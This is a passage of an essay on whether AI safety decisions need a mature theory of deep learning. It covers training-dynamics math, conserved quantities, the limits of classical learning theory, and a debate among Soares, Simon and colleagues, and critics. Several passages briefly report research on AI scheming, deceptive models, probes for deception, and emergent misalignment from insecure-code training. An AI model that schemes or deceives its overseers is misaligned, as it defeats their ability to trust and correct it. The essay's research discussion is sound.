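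They also object that one published case supports its claim of no new cyberattack risk with test results but gives no argument connecting the two. A developer basing a decision on a regularity would have to use that argument to state the measured range and explain why the forecast should hold outside it. OpenAI's governance framework comes close to this by requiring the company to document foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding.

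Feakins and colleagues use a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, as an example of risk reduction. The two organizations reported that a training method cut scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Feakins and colleagues treat the rest as residual risk for the developer to accept or reduce further. A 1% chance of the billion-dollar loss would be 100 times the threshold in the worked example. The scheming rate can't be compared directly with that threshold, because scheming in a test need not cause any damage and nobody has a well-measured factor for converting the test rate into a chance of loss.

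Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for AI. The record they ask for would also be harder to interpret than an aircraft's. An engineer can usually calculate how much a thicker part reduces the chance of a break, but a record that an AI developer filtered a dataset may not show how much the filtering reduced the risk. In Cloud's experiments, the student model still gave harmful answers after training on filtered numbers.

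## What a mature theory would add

A theory of materials lets an engineer calculate how much a thicker part reduces the chance of a break. She can also use it to predict the load at which the part stops behaving normally, the stress at a point where no gauge fits, and whether a shape nobody has built would hold. A fitted curve is a poor guide to these last three. Deep learning has no comparable theory, but researchers have already used partial theories to make each of these kinds of prediction.

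### Where a pattern stops holding

Gradient descent normally lowers the loss a little with each step. For a very simple loss, theorists can calculate when this should stop being true. Take a single weight $x$ and the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}sx^2$, where $s$ is the curvature. The gradient is $sx$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta s)\,x_t$$

If the curvature $s$ is below $2/\eta$, the weight approaches the minimum, and if $s$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, the boundary is 200. At a curvature of 198, the distance to the minimum shrinks to 36% of its starting value after 50 steps, and at 202 it grows to 2.7 times that value. Someone who had only seen the weight settle at curvatures of 50, 100 and 150 would have no reason to expect it to diverge at 202.

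A real network has many weights, and its sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Jeremy Cohen and others trained three kinds of network to classify images, using the whole dataset for every step. At each learning rate, the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there, which Cohen's team called the edge of stability. The simple calculation gave the right boundary but wrongly predicted that training would diverge there.

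Theorists later worked out why. Suppose the curvature depends on a second weight $y$, so that $L = \tfrac{1}{2}s(y)\,x^2$. The gradient in the $y$ direction is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s'(y)\,x^2$$

While $x$ swings back and forth, $x^2$ stays positive, so every step pushes $y$ towards lower curvature. Once the curvature falls below $2/\eta$, the swings die down and the curvature can rise again. Simon and colleagues report that the full version of this theory closely predicts the path of the weights.

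The explanation is still incomplete. It is best developed for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, but developers use small batches and adaptive optimisers. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness of realistic networks rises.

### Quantities nobody had thought to measure

Theorists have used a network's symmetries, such as the freedom to double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, to find quantities that stay fixed during training. In the simplest case, the output depends only on the product $ab$ of two weights. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that product and the steps are very small, $a$ changes at the rate $-bg$ and $b$ at the rate $-ag$. Then

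$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2 - b^2\right) = -2abg + 2abg = 0$$

If the weights $a$ and $b$ start at 3 and 1, $a^2 - b^2$ stays at 8 throughout training, whatever the data. Steps of ordinary size change this difference slightly, and the theory also predicts that change. Each step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta^2 g^2$.

According to Simon and colleagues, researchers first noticed such a quantity in simplified networks and thought it a curiosity. After tracing it to a symmetry, they used the symmetries of other components to find similar quantities in realistic networks. They could derive the generalisation, whereas Balmer had to guess which number in his formula he could vary, and guessed wrong about the constant.

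### Designs nobody had tried

A University of Maryland dissertation, *Science of Deep Learning*, studies how signals travel through very wide networks. In some networks, a small difference between two inputs fades from layer to layer. In others it grows. If each layer enlarges it by 5%, a hundred layers enlarge it about 130 times. Developers usually avoid both problems by carefully choosing the size of the random starting weights. The dissertation derives a quantity that distinguishes the two cases and confirms that it is useful in current architectures. It also presents a way to design networks that don't need this careful choice.

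Simon and colleagues also credit theory with motivating some newer optimisers, but they still consider it an open problem why some optimisers work better than others. A theory can therefore suggest a good design before anyone fully understands why it works.

### How far the theory would reach

These successes all concern the training process, and none would help a developer forecast whether a model will deceive its users. This is partly by design. Learning mechanics, the theory Simon and colleagues expect, deals mainly with totals and averages over many weights and examples. They prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case.

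They compare their theory, learning mechanics, to physics. In this analogy, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts inside a trained network and what each one does, is the biology of deep learning. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is its psychology, the field they place farthest from their own. They concede that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is why people train networks to do it, and nobody has a formula for an honest answer either.

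Averages are also an awkward basis for safety decisions. The gas law, for example, predicts pressure very well but not what any one molecule will do. Physicists can often calculate how far a system will stray from its average, and a theory of deep learning might eventually allow similar calculations for rare behaviour, but this is not yet among the theorists' aims.

The theory could still help indirectly. Many probes of a model's internal activity assume that a concept such as deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations. Simon and colleagues hope to establish when this assumption holds, which would help a developer decide how far to trust a probe. They also argue that governments can't easily regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter. AI rules could then set limits on those variables, as boiler rules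 did on pressure.

A mature theory might also extrapolate more reliably to larger models. Many theorists believe that a large network approximates an infinite one, much as a fine grid approximates a smooth surface. If this is true, predictions derived for infinite networks should become more accurate as models grow. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail mainly in small or specially constructed cases. A curve fitted to small models, by contrast, is least trustworthy for the largest ones. But nobody has proved that large networks approximate infinite ones in this way, or even stated the claim precisely.

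Singular learning theory applies more directly to alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use its free-energy formula to ask when training would favour a simple misaligned solution over a more complex aligned one, although nobody can yet work out the formula's inputs for a real model in advance. They also quote Sumio Watanabe's warning, drawn from the same theory, that checking a network's parameters can't show whether it has learned what its designer intended, because the parameters have no unique role.

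### Objections to building a theory

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that there are many new phenomena to study, that experiments are quick, and that researchers have arrived from physics, neuroscience and other fields. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a fair defence of the research, but it suggests that a mature theory may not arrive in time for decisions about next year's models.

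Sceptics also point out that the systems theorists understand are much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues agree that theory will take considerable time to reach language models, and they put their near-term hopes in "local theories" of particular parts, such as the method for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones. They also note that understanding the basic objects of a field can help in unexpected places, as electromagnetic theory did in medical imaging.

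Others say that the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues want both, but for safety the objection is stronger than their short answer suggests. Whether training on Betley's insecure code made models broadly misaligned depended on what users in the training data had asked for, not on the learning rule. The datasets differed in meaning, which is the part of data that theorists find hardest to describe.

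The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved, and argue that people will need a theory they can read unless they trust AI systems to oversee themselves. But if Pachocki is right that a satisfactory theory will probably need help from more powerful AI, developers will have to decide without the theory whether to build that AI.

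### When theory was misleading

Classical learning theory gives limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Ignoring constants, a typical limit on the gap between the two error rates is

$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures the model's flexibility, which for simple classifiers is about the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the limit is about 4.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is true but useless.

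Many people went further and concluded that such a large model would overfit, memorising its examples and doing badly on new ones. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes how larger networks instead tended to do better on new data. Classical intuition had also suggested that gradient methods would get stuck in poor solutions. Researchers have since studied double descent, in which the error on new data rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. An engineer who expected large models to overfit would have stopped at a small network.

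The classical theory worked well for the models it was built for. Nguyen notes that making those models bigger did not reliably improve them. People went wrong when they applied the theory's lessons to a new kind of model, and fitted formulas usually fail in the same way.

More recent theory has had a similar problem. Early studies of infinitely wide networks used a limit in which features stay fixed during training. The mathematics was exact, but the theory often overestimated how much data real networks need. Simon and colleagues reproduce a small experiment comparing this limit with the one in which features change. A network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three units. With a small multiplier on its output, its weights moved a long way and lined up with those of the three units. With a large multiplier, they hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so someone watching only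 the loss could not have told which limit applied.

Before relying on a prediction derived from first principles, a developer still has to check that the real system meets the theory's assumptions, which usually requires experiments.

### Why practice got ahead

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour means using clear terms, epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge, and operational rigour means making systems perform reliably. In most engineering, reliable performance depends on scientific knowledge. Nguyen argues that in modern AI, testing and optimisation have replaced this knowledge.

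He gives two main reasons. AI developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so they can improve it without understanding it. Doctors can't do this with patients, for practical and ethical reasons. The field also creates what it studies, so scientists have new models to explain before they have finished explaining the last ones. Once larger models reliably performed better, developers had less need for explanations.

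Nguyen thinks that alignment reverses these priorities because it concerns what a system must not do. A developer can raise a score with one method that works, but preventing harm requires considering every way the system could fail. Anthropic's automated researchers fit this distinction, since they could work only on failures that had a benchmark.

### Three positions on theory

Soares believes that theory is necessary. Besides his argument about the first high-stakes attempt, he gives two reasons in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects that researchers who understood how a model works would find a mess of hacks, and that cleaning it up would make the model more capable before making it safer. He also argues that without a mature science, regulators can't tell real solutions from fake ones. He would be more confident if several teams could write small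 programs by hand that do part of what trained networks do, and could predict strange failures before seeing them. He doubts this will happen in time, so he recommends stopping and looking for a way around the problem.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the online companion to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares alignment today to alchemy before chemistry. It notes that submarines became safe after many early ones had flooded or exploded, and argues that alignment can't mature through such failures. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also think theory is necessary, but they want researchers to build it. They acknowledge that it might prove intractable and argue that the work can be necessary even if it is difficult.

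Simon and colleagues expect theory and measurement to develop together. The dissertation *Science of Deep Learning* takes a similar view, which it calls a phenomenological approach. This approach combines observation with theoretical models, so it involves more than fitting a phenomenological law. The dissertation studies networks that learn arithmetic and simple cryptography, and shows that abilities such as grokking appear alongside interpretable structures.

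The Wright brothers are a good precedent for this position. One reader said the opening of Soares's essay sounded like a claim that aerodynamics stopped being a science once people built planes. Another recalled that the brothers had distrusted the published data on wings, built a wind tunnel and tested over 200 wing shapes. Their next glider, in 1902, flew more than 650 feet. A defender of Soares replied that people understand language models much less than the Wrights understood flight, and that machine learning is closer to ancient cooking and medicine. The comparison with the Wrights also leaves out that a glider crash endangers only a few people.

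Some alignment researchers consider such work a poor priority. One of them, responding to a proposal for a safety-oriented science of deep learning, rated it among the least useful areas to work on and invited others to persuade them otherwise. The critic argued that many academics already study why deep learning works without having settled the question, and that any insight might simply make models more capable, since everyone who builds AI wants the answer too. The critic preferred to study alignment failures in existing systems or to reverse-engineer trained networks. The researcher who made the proposal thought the work would help safety more than capability. Another researcher in the discussion said that people had neglected the effort to understand models precisely because training works so well without it.

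| Question of fact | Soares | Simon and colleagues | Critics of the research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will enough theory arrive in time? | Probably not | Parts are useful now, and the main open problems may take a decade | Progress looks too slow |
| Does understanding help safety before capability? | No | They expect it to help both | Supporters have not shown that it does |
| Can developers learn from experiments? | Yes, until a failure could be fatal | Yes, and quickly | Yes, especially from failures in existing systems |

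Researchers could narrow these disagreements by, for example, recording whether each new piece of theory led first to a more capable model or to a better safety test.

Agreement on the facts would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone accepted that releasing a powerful system without a theory carried a 1% chance of irreversible catastrophe, and that waiting ten years for a theory would cut this to 0.1%. In expectation, waiting would be worthwhile if the benefits lost over those ten years were worth less than 0.9% of what the catastrophe would destroy. Someone who counts only people alive today could reject the wait, while someone who also counts future generations could insist on it. Soares would let a developer increase a system's abilities only with a detailed understanding of the system and a solid case that the increase would not be catastrophic. A developer that expects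 competitors to go ahead anyway might accept the same numbers and still refuse to wait, because its own delay would remove much less of the risk.
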